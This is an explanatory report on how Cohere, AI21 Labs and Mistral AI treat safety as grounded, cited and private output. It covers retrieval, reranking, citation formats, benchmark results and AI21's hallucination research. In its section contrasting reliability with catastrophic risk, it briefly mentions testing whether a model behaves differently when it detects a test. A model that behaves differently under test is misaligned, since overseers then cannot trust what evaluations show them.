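# Grounded generation and hallucination reduction as the safety agenda of Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral AI

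## The three companies and the two meanings of safety

Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral AI build large language models, the software behind chatbots, and sell them mainly to businesses and governments. Cohere was founded in Toronto, AI21 Labs in Israel and Mistral in Paris. When they talk about safe AI, they mostly mean accurate answers that users can trace to a source, and customer data that stays private and secure. Much AI safety research instead concerns the risk that people will use powerful models to cause mass harm, or that such models will come to pursue aims nobody intended.

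That gap may mean that the companies are doing real safety work on problems people meet every day, or that they have redefined "safety" so that the gravest risks become the job of larger labs. Both may be partly true. Judging this requires knowing what the products do and how well they do it, starting with hallucination, the fault they are meant to fix.

### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

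A language model produces text one small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

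P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. Developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

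The formula has no term for truth. True statements often get a high probability anyway, because the training text repeats them. For example, "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in a great many places. Errors are more likely when the training text says little about a subject. Suppose someone asks in what year a mid-sized firm opened its Lyon office, and the model gives 24% to 2014, 21% to 2016, 17% to 2011 and spreads the rest over other years. The program picks a year, and the sentence sounds equally confident whichever year it picks. The reader never sees the spread of probabilities, which hinted at doubt. Later tokens then build on the year as if it were settled, so a bad guess can grow into a paragraph about the firm's expansion. Developers can train a model to answer that it does not know, but the training works imperfectly.

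Hallucination is fluent model output that is false or that its sources do not support. Even a low rate matters in business use, because a single answer can contain many claims. If a model gets each claim right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about one in three answers with twenty claims would contain a mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). In practice, the errors are not quite independent.

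### Faithfulness and factuality

That definition of hallucination combines a lack of faithfulness with a lack of factuality, two faults that can occur separately. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the documents the model received, even if those documents are false, and factual if it agrees with the world.

Suppose a company's 2024 travel policy allows €60 a day for meals. In March 2026 the finance department lowers the limit to €45, but nobody replaces the old file in the collection that the company's AI assistant searches. When an employee asks for the limit, the assistant answers "€60". This answer is faithful because it matches the document, but it is wrong, and the employee will be out of pocket. If the assistant had guessed "€45", its answer would have been factual but unfaithful, and a reviewer comparing it with the file would have marked it as an error.

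A vendor has far more control over faithfulness than over factuality. Testing faithfulness means comparing the model's answer with its source documents. Testing factuality requires knowing the facts, and when the subject is a company's internal rules, often only the company knows them. When a vendor publishes a hallucination rate, it matters a good deal which of the two it measured, because a perfectly faithful model still repeats any errors in its documents.

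### Retrieval, grounding and citation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means searching a document collection and having the model answer from the passages found. In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question too, and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The software adds the top few passages to the model's input along with the question. A company can change the answers by replacing a file, without retraining the model.

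In grounded generation, the model answers from the supplied documents and marks which passage supports which statement. Retrieval alone does not ensure this, because a model can receive the right passage and still answer from what it learned in training, or blend the two. Developers therefore train models to rely on the passages, and in some products to decline when the passages contain no answer.

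An inline citation links a span of the answer to the passage said to support it. In the travel example, the words "€60 a day" would link to a paragraph of the 2024 policy. When the model itself generates the link, the link can be as wrong as the sentence. Even so, a citation gives the reader something to check. An employee who opened the file might notice its date, whereas making the model more faithful to the file would not have alerted them to it.

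### Safety as reliability, and safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Grounding and citation belong to what can be called the reliability framing, the view that AI safety for business means accurate, sourced, private and secure output. In this view, the harm is a wrong answer or a leaked document, and it falls mostly on the customer or the customer's clients. For example, a bank might misstate a lending rule, or patient records might leave a hospital's network. Such failures happen often enough that a vendor can measure them, and a customer who suffers from them can complain or leave.

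Much of the framing concerns privacy and control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) presents Cohere's technology as a way for organisations to control where they keep sensitive data, how they use it and who has access. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes four kinds of control: data that stays inside the organisation, models it can customise, private computing capacity, and live systems it can audit. In both titles, "sovereign" means roughly this kind of control, whether a company or a whole country holds it.

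The second meaning of safety covers alignment research and work on catastrophic risk. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, such as from AI-assisted biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or from loss of control of AI systems. Most of the people at risk are not customers. Developers cannot wait for failures and count them, so they have to gather evidence beforehand by testing, for example, whether a model gives a would-be attacker real help or behaves differently when it shows signs of detecting a test. Some developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from their models.

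A model can do well by one standard of safety and badly by the other. Suppose a user supplies several papers on a dangerous virus and asks how to make it spread more easily. An answer that is faithful to the papers and cites them correctly on every line would be fully reliable, but it is exactly what a researcher on catastrophic risk wants to prevent. A model that refuses all such requests may still invent a clause when asked about a contract.

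Sometimes a property that is good by one standard is bad by the other. Mistral releases models with open weights, meaning that it publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, who argues that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". A manufacturer that fears losing its supplier will take this as a guarantee, but someone worried about misuse will take it to mean that nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

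### Cohere

Three former University of Toronto computer science students, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, founded Cohere, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Gomez is its chief executive. In its latest funding announcement, Cohere (2026) calls itself a provider of sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments.

Its main product for such customers is a platform called North. *North 2*, Cohere's announcement of the October 2026 version, describes software for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Customers can run it in the cloud, on their own premises or "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks), using Cohere's models or another company's. Some of what Cohere offers as safety is therefore part of the software around the model and doesn't depend on who built the model.

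Cohere has grown quickly. On October 29, 2026 it announced the first close of a funding round with a target of C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that the companies of Schwarz Group, a large European retailer, lead the round, and that Nvidia and the Canadian government are also investing. Dina also cites Bloomberg's valuation of US$20.5 billion, which looks lower mainly because it leaves out the new money. Adding up to US$5 billion brings it close to Cohere's figure. Cohere declined to say how much investors had already committed toward the target, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

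Cohere counts 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier, including the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and PwC. Its annual recurring revenue rose by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. Both figures come from Dina. If customers multiplied by twenty while revenue not quite tripled, the average customer now pays about a seventh of what the average customer paid before. Perhaps most of the new accounts are small or just starting, or perhaps Cohere has changed what it counts as a customer.

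The Canadian government will put in up to C$1.6 billion in stages, and Cohere has made commitments in return. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, these include creating at least 1,000 new technical jobs by 2030, spending at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada, and keeping its headquarters in the country. Cohere has also committed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the safe development and use of advanced AI. This commitment comes closest to the second meaning of safety, but unlike those on jobs and computing, it has no figure or deadline.

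Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company with close ties to the public sector. The two announced the plan in April 2026, and Cohere announced a signed agreement on September 16. The combined company would operate as Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre at Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, would become chief operating officer. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, gives a value of $20 billion. That is so close to Bloomberg's October valuation of Cohere that it is probably the value of the merged company, not the price of Aleph Alpha alone.

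The merger still needed final regulatory approvals when the companies signed. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that it has closed, so they are best regarded as two companies that have agreed to merge.

### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The company released its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, later that year. Nolan writes that Mistral's models have generally trailed the top American systems, and that closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead in overall capability when Mistral released its newest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026.

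Investors have still backed Mistral heavily. It raised €3 billion in its latest round at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which it calls the largest equity round by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led the previous one and is also a customer. Mistral operates in 20 countries and says it supplies more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. It sells computing capacity and finished products along with its models. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask most for "business continuity", because they fear they could lose access to a supplier of closed models.

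### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs, founded six years before Mistral, is the oldest of the companies whose founding dates are available here, and it is now by far the smallest.

Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor at Stanford and former senior scientist at Google, founded AI21 Labs in 2017 with the entrepreneur Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua, who also runs the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Orbach (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, puts AI21's total funding at about $636 million. Its last large funding round, with Google, Intel and Nvidia among the investors, valued the company at $1.4 billion.

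AI21's position in 2026 is much weaker than that history suggests. In May it cut its staff from 180 to 70 and signed a deal worth tens of millions of dollars with the cloud company Nebius. By July, Shashua had told the company that he meant to leave both it and its board. In *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, Gilad (2026) counts four changes in AI21's business focus. Shoham and Goshen remain and are promoting a new product that has Nvidia's support.

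The three companies are therefore in different positions to keep the same promise of safe AI. Cohere can build controls into a platform that it keeps developing, even when the platform runs another developer's model. Mistral gives up control over every downloaded copy of its models. AI21 has 70 people for all its work, and some of its best-known work on grounding may belong to a strategy it has since dropped. These differences are large enough that the companies need to be discussed separately.

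## Cohere: answers with inline citations

Command is Cohere's family of language models. When a developer supplies documents along with a question, a Command model can return an answer with citations that link specific words to the supplied documents. The quality of that answer depends heavily on earlier steps, for which Cohere sells two other kinds of model. Embed models find candidate passages, and Rerank models sort them.

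### From a question to a few passages

Before anyone asks a question, a developer cuts the company's files into chunks, often a few paragraphs each, because the files are usually too long and too mixed to search whole. Chunk size is a compromise, because the vector for an entire handbook blends dozens of subjects and matches none of them well, while a one-sentence chunk may lose the heading that shows whom a rule applies to. Chunk size also affects how useful the citations are, since Cohere's citations point to whatever pieces of text the developer supplied, even if a piece is thirty pages long.

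An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector. Cohere's *Embed 5* introduces the current version, which comes in Pro and Fast tiers. Cohere's tutorial on building such a system has the developer label the chunks as documents and the question as a query, so that the model treats them differently. The software stores the vectors, so each chunk needs embedding only once.

A Command model can first turn a question into search queries. In the tutorial, a question about staying in touch with the company and about team events becomes two queries, one for each topic. For "What is 2 + 2" the model produces no query, because it is instructed to answer directly when a search is unlikely to help. This saves time on arithmetic, but also means the model's own output determines whether any documents will support an answer.

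The software also embeds each query and compares it with every chunk, for example by the cosine similarity given earlier, q·d / (|q||d|). The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results. Cohere's tutorial uses the dot product alone, which equals the cosine similarity if every vector has length 1.

This search is fast because the chunk vectors already exist when the question comes in. It is also rough, because the embedding model produced those vectors without information about what people would ask. A reranker takes the question and a chunk together and gives the pair a relevance score, a method that Maginative's *Cohere Announces Rerank 3.5* calls cross-encoding. The reranker has to process every pair afresh, so developers use it only on a shortlist. Microsoft's *Cohere-rerank-v3-english*, a catalogue page for an older version,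 suggests the top 100 results of an initial search. 李 (2026), in *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型*, gives a price of $0.05 per million tokens for Rerank 5 Pro, the current top version. At that price, reranking 100 chunks of 500 tokens costs about a quarter of a cent.

Rerank 5, which Cohere released on October 21, 2026, gives scores between 0 and 1 that the company calls calibrated. Calibrated scores work as probabilities, so among many chunks that score 0.7, about 70% should be useful. 李 reports recommended cut-offs of about 0.5 for Pro and 0.45 for Fast. When no chunk reaches the cut-off, the program can reply "I don't know" instead of passing weak material to the language model, which might hallucinate an answer from it.

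Developers would still be wise to test the cut-off on their own files. In Cohere's tutorial, someone asks how to get to know their teammates. The embedding search ranks a note on team-building first, with a score of 0.31, and a note on joining Slack channels third, with 0.21. The reranker moves the Slack note to the top, which is the improvement the tutorial is meant to show. But the printed reranker scores are 0.0021 for the Slack note and 0.0014 for the team-building note, so a cut-off of 0.5 would discard both, even though both help answer the question. These scores may be left over from an earlier reranker, since most rerankers' scores have been useful only for ordering results.

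Rerank 5 also has a feature called Context Focus, which picks out the relevant passages inside each document. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks about one expense rule and needs only a few passages from a long handbook. Sending less text to the language model saves money, but an exception to the rule may be in a paragraph that scored too low to be included. Cohere warns that broad requests, such as summaries, need the full document, and that tables, forms and code split less cleanly than prose.

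### A worked example

Suppose an employee asks, "How much notice must I give before parental leave?" The company has three short documents. Each vector in this invented example has three numbers, though a real one would have far more. The question's vector is (2, 2, 1).

| Document | Text | Vector | Similarity | Rerank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | Employees can take 16 weeks of paid parental leave. | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.61 |
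| Annual leave | Employees get 25 days of paid annual leave a year. | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| HR deadlines | New parents must tell HR eight weeks before their time off starts. | (6, 2, −3) | 0.62 | 0.95 |

For the parental leave document, the dot product is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89.

Only the HR document answers the question, but it ranks last by similarity. Its text contains neither "notice" nor "parental leave", while the annual leave document is worded more like the question. The reranker puts the HR document first. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program passes the HR and parental leave documents to the Command model and drops the annual leave document. If the program had kept the two most similar documents instead, the model would not have received the answer.

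The model then writes:

> You must tell HR eight weeks before your leave starts. You can take 16 weeks of paid leave. HR usually replies within a week.

Cohere's software returns the citations as a separate list. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, each citation object contains the start and end of a span in the answer, the text of the span and its source or sources. In the samples there, positions count from 0 and the end is the position just after the last cited character. The list for this answer might be:

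| Start | End | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53 | eight weeks before your leave starts | HR deadlines |
| 68 | 90 | 16 weeks of paid leave | Parental leave |

Each source in the list includes a copy of the document, so an interface can display it beside the answer.

No document supports the last sentence, which runs from character 92 to the end, and it has no citation. It might still be true. The missing citation is a useful warning if the reader can see it, but the format has no field that marks text as unsupported. A developer who wants to warn readers has to find and flag uncited sentences, and a simple rule for this will also flag greetings.

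Citing the HR document for that sentence would be worse, because the answer would then look fully sourced. The reader would discover the mistake only by opening the document and finding nothing about reply times.

The reader can check whether each cited document supports the words attached to it, which takes seconds with documents this short. Omissions are much harder to catch. If the company also required parents of twins to give twelve weeks' notice, and the search did not return that rule, both citations above would still be correct, but a parent of twins who relied on the answer would give notice too late.

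Readers should also compare the whole sentence with the source, because the cited span can be very short. In one of Cohere's samples, an answer about emperor penguins includes the sentence "They only live in Antarctica", and the citation covers just the word "Antarctica". The source does support "only" in this case, but the citation doesn't cover it, and a word like that can change the meaning of a sentence.

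### How the Command models learned to cite

Cohere describes the training in *Command A* (2025), a technical report on its 111-billion-parameter model of the same name. Each training example for citation begins with a user's request and a list of available tools, which may include a search engine. It then gives the reasoning about which tools to use, the tool calls and their results, and ends with an answer that cites those results. The model learned to produce citations from these examples much as it learned to produce words.

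A Command model generates its citations as text, like the rest of the answer. Cohere's citation guide doesn't describe a separate program that checks whether a source supports the part of the answer that cites it.

People wrote or corrected some of the training examples, and language models generated others. Cohere used its own specially trained annotators, and several of them reviewed each example that the model would imitate directly. For the generated examples, a language model produced the whole sequence from reasoning to answer, and other language models rated its quality. This is far cheaper than human review, but mistakes that the rating models tend to miss can enter the training data.

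After this imitation stage, Cohere trained the model on preferences between answers, with at least three annotators voting on each comparison. It used a method called Contrastive Policy Gradient. For two answers to the same request, the training algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = [(R₁ − R₂) − β(ln r₁ − ln r₂)]²

R₁ and R₂ are the reward scores of the two answers. r₁ is the probability the model now gives answer 1 divided by the probability a fixed reference version gives it, and r₂ is the same ratio for answer 2. The loss is zero when ln r₁ − ln r₂ equals (R₁ − R₂)/β, so the model must shift further towards the better answer when the gap in reward is larger. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference version. For example, if answer 1 leads by one point and β is 0.5, the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 must rise to e², or about 7.4, times their value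 in the reference version.

This improves the model's citations only if the rewards reflect citation quality. The report's main text doesn't specify how much weight annotators gave to citations compared with, say, clear style.

Cohere also divided the later training among six specialist versions of the model: one each for code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, languages and long documents. It then averaged their parameters, with weights that its engineers found largely by trial:

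θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆, where the weights w add up to 1

θ₁ to θ₆ are the parameters of the six specialists and θ those of the merged model. Merging cost only 1.8% of the specialists' performance on average, and retrieval was among the skills that survived it best. In this report, hallucination comes up under retrieval. The section on safety is about harmful content, which customers can restrict through what Cohere calls safety modes. Cohere's engineers evidently sort the two subjects differently from its marketing, where accurate and private output is a large part of what makes AI safe.

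The citation format has hardly changed. A sample in the citation guide uses an August 2024 version of Command R, the family before Command A, and its output has the same fields as samples from Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026. Cohere publishes the weights of Command A+, and the model card, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, describes how the model marks citations. The model writes one tag before the cited words and another after them, and the second tag lists the supporting results by number. Citations are on by default in Cohere's hosted service, but someone who downloads the model and runs it with the card's instructions has to switch them on.

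### Citing during the answer or after it

Cohere offers two citation modes for streamed answers, which appear on the screen piece by piece as the model produces them. In "fast" mode, the model produces each citation as it reaches the words that need it. In "accurate" mode, the default, it finishes the answer before adding citations.

Cohere says accurate mode may be slightly slower but aligns citations more precisely with the final text. It says fast mode lets a reader trace a statement immediately, but with slightly less relevant citations. The company's guides don't quantify the delay or the loss of precision. In Cohere's penguin sample, fast mode puts three citations in a single sentence, including one after "The tallest penguins", which only repeats the question. The guide also illustrates accurate mode with code that requests fast mode, so a developer who copies it will get fast mode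 instead.

In "accurate" mode, the name refers to the citations and does not mean that the answer is accurate. The model finishes the answer before adding citations, so it can leave an invented sentence uncited but cannot remove it, and with streaming the reader has already seen it. In fast mode, the citations become part of the text that the model continues from, which could plausibly keep the following words closer to the sources, but Cohere does not report having tested this.

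Adding citations after the answer is written can also hide where a statement came from. The model may write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation still helps a reader who only wants to check whether the sentence is true, but a company that corrects the document may find that the answer stays the same. Citing while writing the answer can at best reduce this problem, because a model can attach a correct citation to words it would have written anyway.

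### Citations to the output of tools

An agent gets much of its material by calling tools, such as a sales database or a weather service. Cohere's *Citations for tool use (function calling)* describes a format in which each tool result counts as a source, much like a document. In the guide's sample answer, "It is currently 24°C in Madrid and 28°C in Brasilia", each temperature has its own citation, which includes a copy of what the tool returned.

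A reader can confirm from this that the tool returned 24°C for Madrid. But the sample's "weather service" is a few lines of code with fixed temperatures for three cities, so the answer would be the same whatever the weather. Every citation is correct and the temperatures match the tool's output, yet nothing supports the word "currently". The gap between faithfulness and factuality appears again here, and it is harder to notice because a figure from a tool looks like a fresh measurement.

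Tools also add a step that can fail without the citation showing it. In the Command A+ model card's example, an agent looks up sales for September 29, 2023 and gets a total of 10,000 from 250 units. If it had asked for September 28 by mistake, it would have cited that day's figures correctly in an answer about the 29th. To catch the error, a reader would need to see the date in the call as well as the result. Cohere's automatically generated source IDs identify the call, so a developer can look up the request and display it.

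Calculated figures are also harder to check. If the agent went on to say that the average price was 40, that number would not appear in any tool's output. The tags can list several results for one span, even from different calls, but they do not record the arithmetic that connects them. When an agent changes an order or emails a customer, citations cover only what it writes about the action afterwards.

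### What Cohere's own tests show

Cohere's documentation page *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* describes generating text from supplied documents as "minimizing hallucinations". The company's most detailed evidence is in *Command A*, which compares the model of that name with Command R+ Refresh, an updated version of its predecessor, and with other companies' models of the time.

Cohere's main test used questions about technical documentation and workplace policies. Some questions needed material from several passages, and others could not be answered from the supplied documents. Human annotators wrote the reference answers. Cohere scored correctness from 1 to 5 with an existing measure, and language models judged whether each model had distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

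| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.73 | 96% | 91% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 4.25 | 78% | 95% |
| Command R7B (a small model) | 4.32 | 86% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 4.72 | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 4.66 | 94% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.61 | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.58 | 93% | 86% |

Command A has the best correctness score, but it leads Claude by only a hundredth of a point, which is probably too little to be meaningful. To compare it with the older Command R+ Refresh, suppose that employees ask 1,000 questions, 800 of which can be answered from the documents. At these rates, Command R+ Refresh would wrongly decline 176 of the 800 and answer 10 of the 200 that it should have declined. Command A would wrongly decline only 32, but it would answer 18 that it should have declined. The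 newer model is far more useful overall, but it gives nearly twice as many answers that the documents can't support. A help desk would probably accept that increase, while a hospital pharmacy, where an unsupported answer could do more harm, might prefer the older model.

*Command A* describes the correctness measure as checking both that answers match the supplied context and that they are factually correct. Because the measure combines both checks into a single score, readers can't tell which one failed.

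In public tests of answering questions from documents, language models judged each answer against a reference. Command A scored 72.9 on ChatRAGBench, which averages ten sets of conversations, against 66.6 for GPT-4o and 40.3 for DeepSeek V3. Command A and GPT-4o tied at 92.1 on HotPotQA, which supplies the documents. Bamboogle and StrategyQA require a model to run its own searches and combine the results. The two models tied at 76.0 on Bamboogle, and GPT-4o led 81.2 to 76.7 on StrategyQA. Command A was about level with GPT-4o, the best competitor in this group. Its clearest win was in long conversations, which may be the most realistic setting for an office assistant.

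Those comparisons are now old. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy in answering questions from a company's cloud files improved by 20% over Command A Reasoning, an earlier model in the series. Cohere ran this test itself, again with language models as judges, and included no other company's model. Cohere also doesn't say whether 20% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. If the earlier score was 50%, the new one would be 70% under the first reading and 60% under the second.

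The evidence for Rerank 5 is more recent and includes comparisons with competitors. 李 reports that the Pro version came first on 39 of 46 public datasets. On BRIGHT, a search test that requires reasoning about what a question needs, it scored 82.2, which is 12.4 points above its predecessor. In a test of agents that search for information, the full system used up to 41% fewer tokens than one based on BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and the share of correct answers rose from 39% to 52%. That is a large gain, but the agents still got nearly half of the questions wrong, and even with better search, a good answer also depends on the language model.

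How Cohere measures search quality has also changed. The usual measure, nDCG@10, gives credit for each relevant document in the top ten, and more credit the higher it appears:

DCG@10 = rel₁/log₂2 + rel₂/log₂3 + … + rel₁₀/log₂11

relᵢ is the relevance grade of the document in position i. Dividing by the score of the best possible order gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. A relevant document in third place earns half as much as it would in first, because log₂4 = 2. The grades come from labels that people made beforehand, so a good document that nobody labelled counts as irrelevant. In Cohere's *RCP-nDCG@10*, published three weeks before Rerank 5, the company replaces the labels with an AI judge that grades every document by the same written criteria. Cohere says that it validated the method against human judgment and optimized its new search models for it. The objection to the old labels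 is fair. But if the judge favours, for example, passages that repeat the question's wording, a search model optimized for its grades will probably learn to favour them too.

None of these tests measures the citations, although they are the most distinctive part of the product. Two simple rates would do it:

citation precision = citations whose source supports the cited words / all citations

citation recall = statements that a citation properly supports / all statements that need support

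In the parental leave example, precision is 2/2, or 100%. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because one sentence has no support. Cohere reports neither citation precision nor citation recall in the main text of *Command A*, or in the announcement or model card for Command A+. Outside researchers have measured citation quality in other systems, as a later section describes, so the lack of a standard method does little to justify the omission.

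Cohere's results are also harder to check because the workplace questions are an internal test set and Cohere lists the architecture of Rerank 5 only as "Proprietary". A bank that wants to know how often the citations fail would have to check a random sample of its own answers by hand. If about 5% of citations are wrong, it would need to check roughly 450 citations to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

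## AI21 Labs: answers restricted to supplied documents

Cohere's citations help a reader check an answer after the model has written it. In 2023 AI21 Labs promised something stronger, a product that would return only accurate answers drawn from a customer's own documents. Two papers its researchers published that year help in judging that promise. One tested the effect of adding a retrieved passage to the input of a language model that had not been trained to use such passages. The other measured how often models favour a true sentence over slightly altered false ones.

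### Retrieval without retraining

Most earlier systems for combining search with a language model changed the model's internal design or trained it further. That is expensive, and a customer who reaches the model only through another company's service can't do it at all. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tried a much simpler method, which they call In-Context RALM. A program finds a relevant passage, pastes it in front of the text so far and lets the unchanged model continue. In the probability formula given earlier, each factor P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) becomes

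P(wᵢ | d, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where d is the retrieved passage. The model's parameters stay the same.

The program repeats the search as the text grows, because a passage that helped with one sentence may be useless for the next. In the main experiments, it searched after every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as its query. At that rate, a 400-token answer takes 100 searches, and after each one the model must reprocess the preceding text with the new passage in front. Searching less often saved time but made the predictions worse.

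The old keyword-search formula BM25 beat three neural retrievers that compare vectors. Nobody had adapted those retrievers to this task, so the result is weak evidence about the embedding models that Cohere sells today.

Ram and colleagues measured the benefit mainly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts a text that people have already written:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

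Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 20.0 alone and 16.6 with retrieval. Using a separately trained reranker to choose among the top 16 passages lowered it to 15.4. With that reranker, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.7, slightly better than the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, had without retrieval.

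The gains were smaller for stronger models. Retrieval cut the perplexity of Meta's LLaMA models by about 11% at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but by only 3% at 33 billion. LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia, and the largest of these models had perhaps learned enough of it that retrieved passages added little. That explanation wouldn't apply to a company's private files, which outside models haven't been trained on.

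Answering questions is closer to what customers want. In this test, the program supplied two Wikipedia passages with each question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

| Model | Natural Questions, alone | With passages | TriviaQA, alone | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.3% | 28.0% | 47.5% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.0% | 31.0% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
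| LLaMA-33B | 13.7% | 32.3% | 58.3% | 62.7% |

On Natural Questions, the smallest model with two retrieved passages scored twice as high as the largest model without them, which is a strong case for adding search rather than making the model larger. The best system still missed two thirds of the questions. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently. In other cases, the search may have returned the wrong passage, or the model may have had the right one and not used it. A single score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

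In-Context RALM alone is not enough for a product that restricts answers to the supplied documents, because the model can still generate text from its training instead of the passage.

### Ranking true sentences above false ones

Perplexity is also a poor measure of truth because it gives a model as much credit for predicting routine phrases as for predicting dates, even though customers are more likely to complain about a wrong date. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced FACTOR, a test designed to isolate the facts.

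The test takes a sentence from a real document, with all the text before it, and adds three false versions of the sentence. In one example, a man named Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. In false versions, he gets the job in 1987, declines it, or takes it before his previous term ends instead of after. An OpenAI model wrote the false versions. Software then discarded any that did not contradict the original, and any that read so awkwardly that a model could pick out the true sentence by its fluency alone.

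For each version c, the test computes the average log-probability per token, given the preceding text t:

score(c) = ln P(c | t) / |c|

|c| is the number of tokens in the version. The model passes if the true sentence has the highest score of the four. Guessing would give 25%.

Muhlgay and colleagues made 2,994 such items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from experts' answers to questions in fields such as medicine and law. The best scores among the models they tested, which had up to 66 billion parameters, were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on the experts' answers. The news score was the highest even though the articles were newer than the models' training data, so the models can't have memorised them. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the earlier part of a news story reveals more about what comes next. If so, a FACTOR score partly measures how well a model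 uses the text it is given, which grounding depends on.

People also checked samples of the false versions. About 98% were false, but only 84% to 87% were internally consistent. A model could reject some of the inconsistent ones without knowing the fact, so the scores may be slightly too high.

FACTOR and perplexity sometimes ranked models differently. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had a slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6), but OPT-66B scored higher on FACTOR (57.7% against 53.5%). To find out which measure to trust, Muhlgay and colleagues had both models write freely from the point where the fact should appear, and people judged the results. Excluding texts that never mentioned the fact, OPT-66B got it right 38.8% of the time and GPT-J 24.8%, which matched FACTOR's ranking.

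In the same experiment, OPT-66B's own writing was true only 46.6% of the time on items where it had scored the true sentence above the false one. The invented example of the Lyon office helps to explain how a model can rank the right answer first and still usually write something else. If 2014 is the right year, the model passes because it gives 2014 the highest probability, 24%. But a program that picks years at random according to the model's probabilities will write a wrong year 76% of the time.

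Retrieval improved the Wikipedia score of every model in the comparison, but proportionally less than it improved perplexity. A retrieved passage evidently helps a model more with the wording and subject of a text than with the facts. AI21's researchers therefore had good evidence that supplying documents makes models more truthful but still leaves them well short of reliable.

### Contextual Answers and the cost of refusing

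AI21 launched Contextual Answers in July 2023, the month the FACTOR paper first appeared. A customer uploads files such as manuals, policies or financial reports, and employees or clients ask questions about them in ordinary language. According to the launch release, carried in AIwire's *AI21 Labs Introduces Contextual Answers, a Plug-and-Play Solution to Enhance Business Efficiency* (2023), AI21 engineered the software "to only return fully accurate, relevant answers" from those files, "preventing hallucinations". SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs announces a plug-and-play tool that promises to fix AI hallucinations* (2023) went further, describing the tool as banishing hallucinations forever.

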